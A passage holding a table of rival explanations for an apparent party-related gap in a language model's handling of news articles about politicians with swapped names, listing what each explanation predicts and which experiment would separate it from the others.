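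### Rival explanations and how to separate them

| Explanation | What it predicts | What separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The average difference approaches zero as articles are added | Reruns and a larger collection |
| Editing damage | The feature shifts the same way in both directions of the swap | Both directions, or articles about a third politician |
| Party | The gap appears between the parties among politicians who are otherwise alike | Many politicians, or a fictional one whose party label changes |
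| Fame | The gap follows news coverage within each party | Politicians of both parties with similar coverage |
| Form of the name | Unknown people with similar names show the same gap | Invented people whose names have the same number of tokens |
| Outdated knowledge | Errors follow changes of office after training ended, in either party | People who changed office before and after that date, and a newer model |
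| Knowledge conflict | The gap is largest where the altered article contradicts known facts | Separate results for articles that fit both politicians |
| Pretraining | The pattern survives different fine-tuning data | One pretrained model with several kinds of fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning | The pattern changes with the fine-tuning data | The same comparison, plus politicians absent from that data |
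| Prompt or decoding | The gap changes with the instruction or the temperature | Several prompts and temperatures on the same pairs |
| Sound news judgment | Editors' summaries show a similar gap | Editors who each see only one version |
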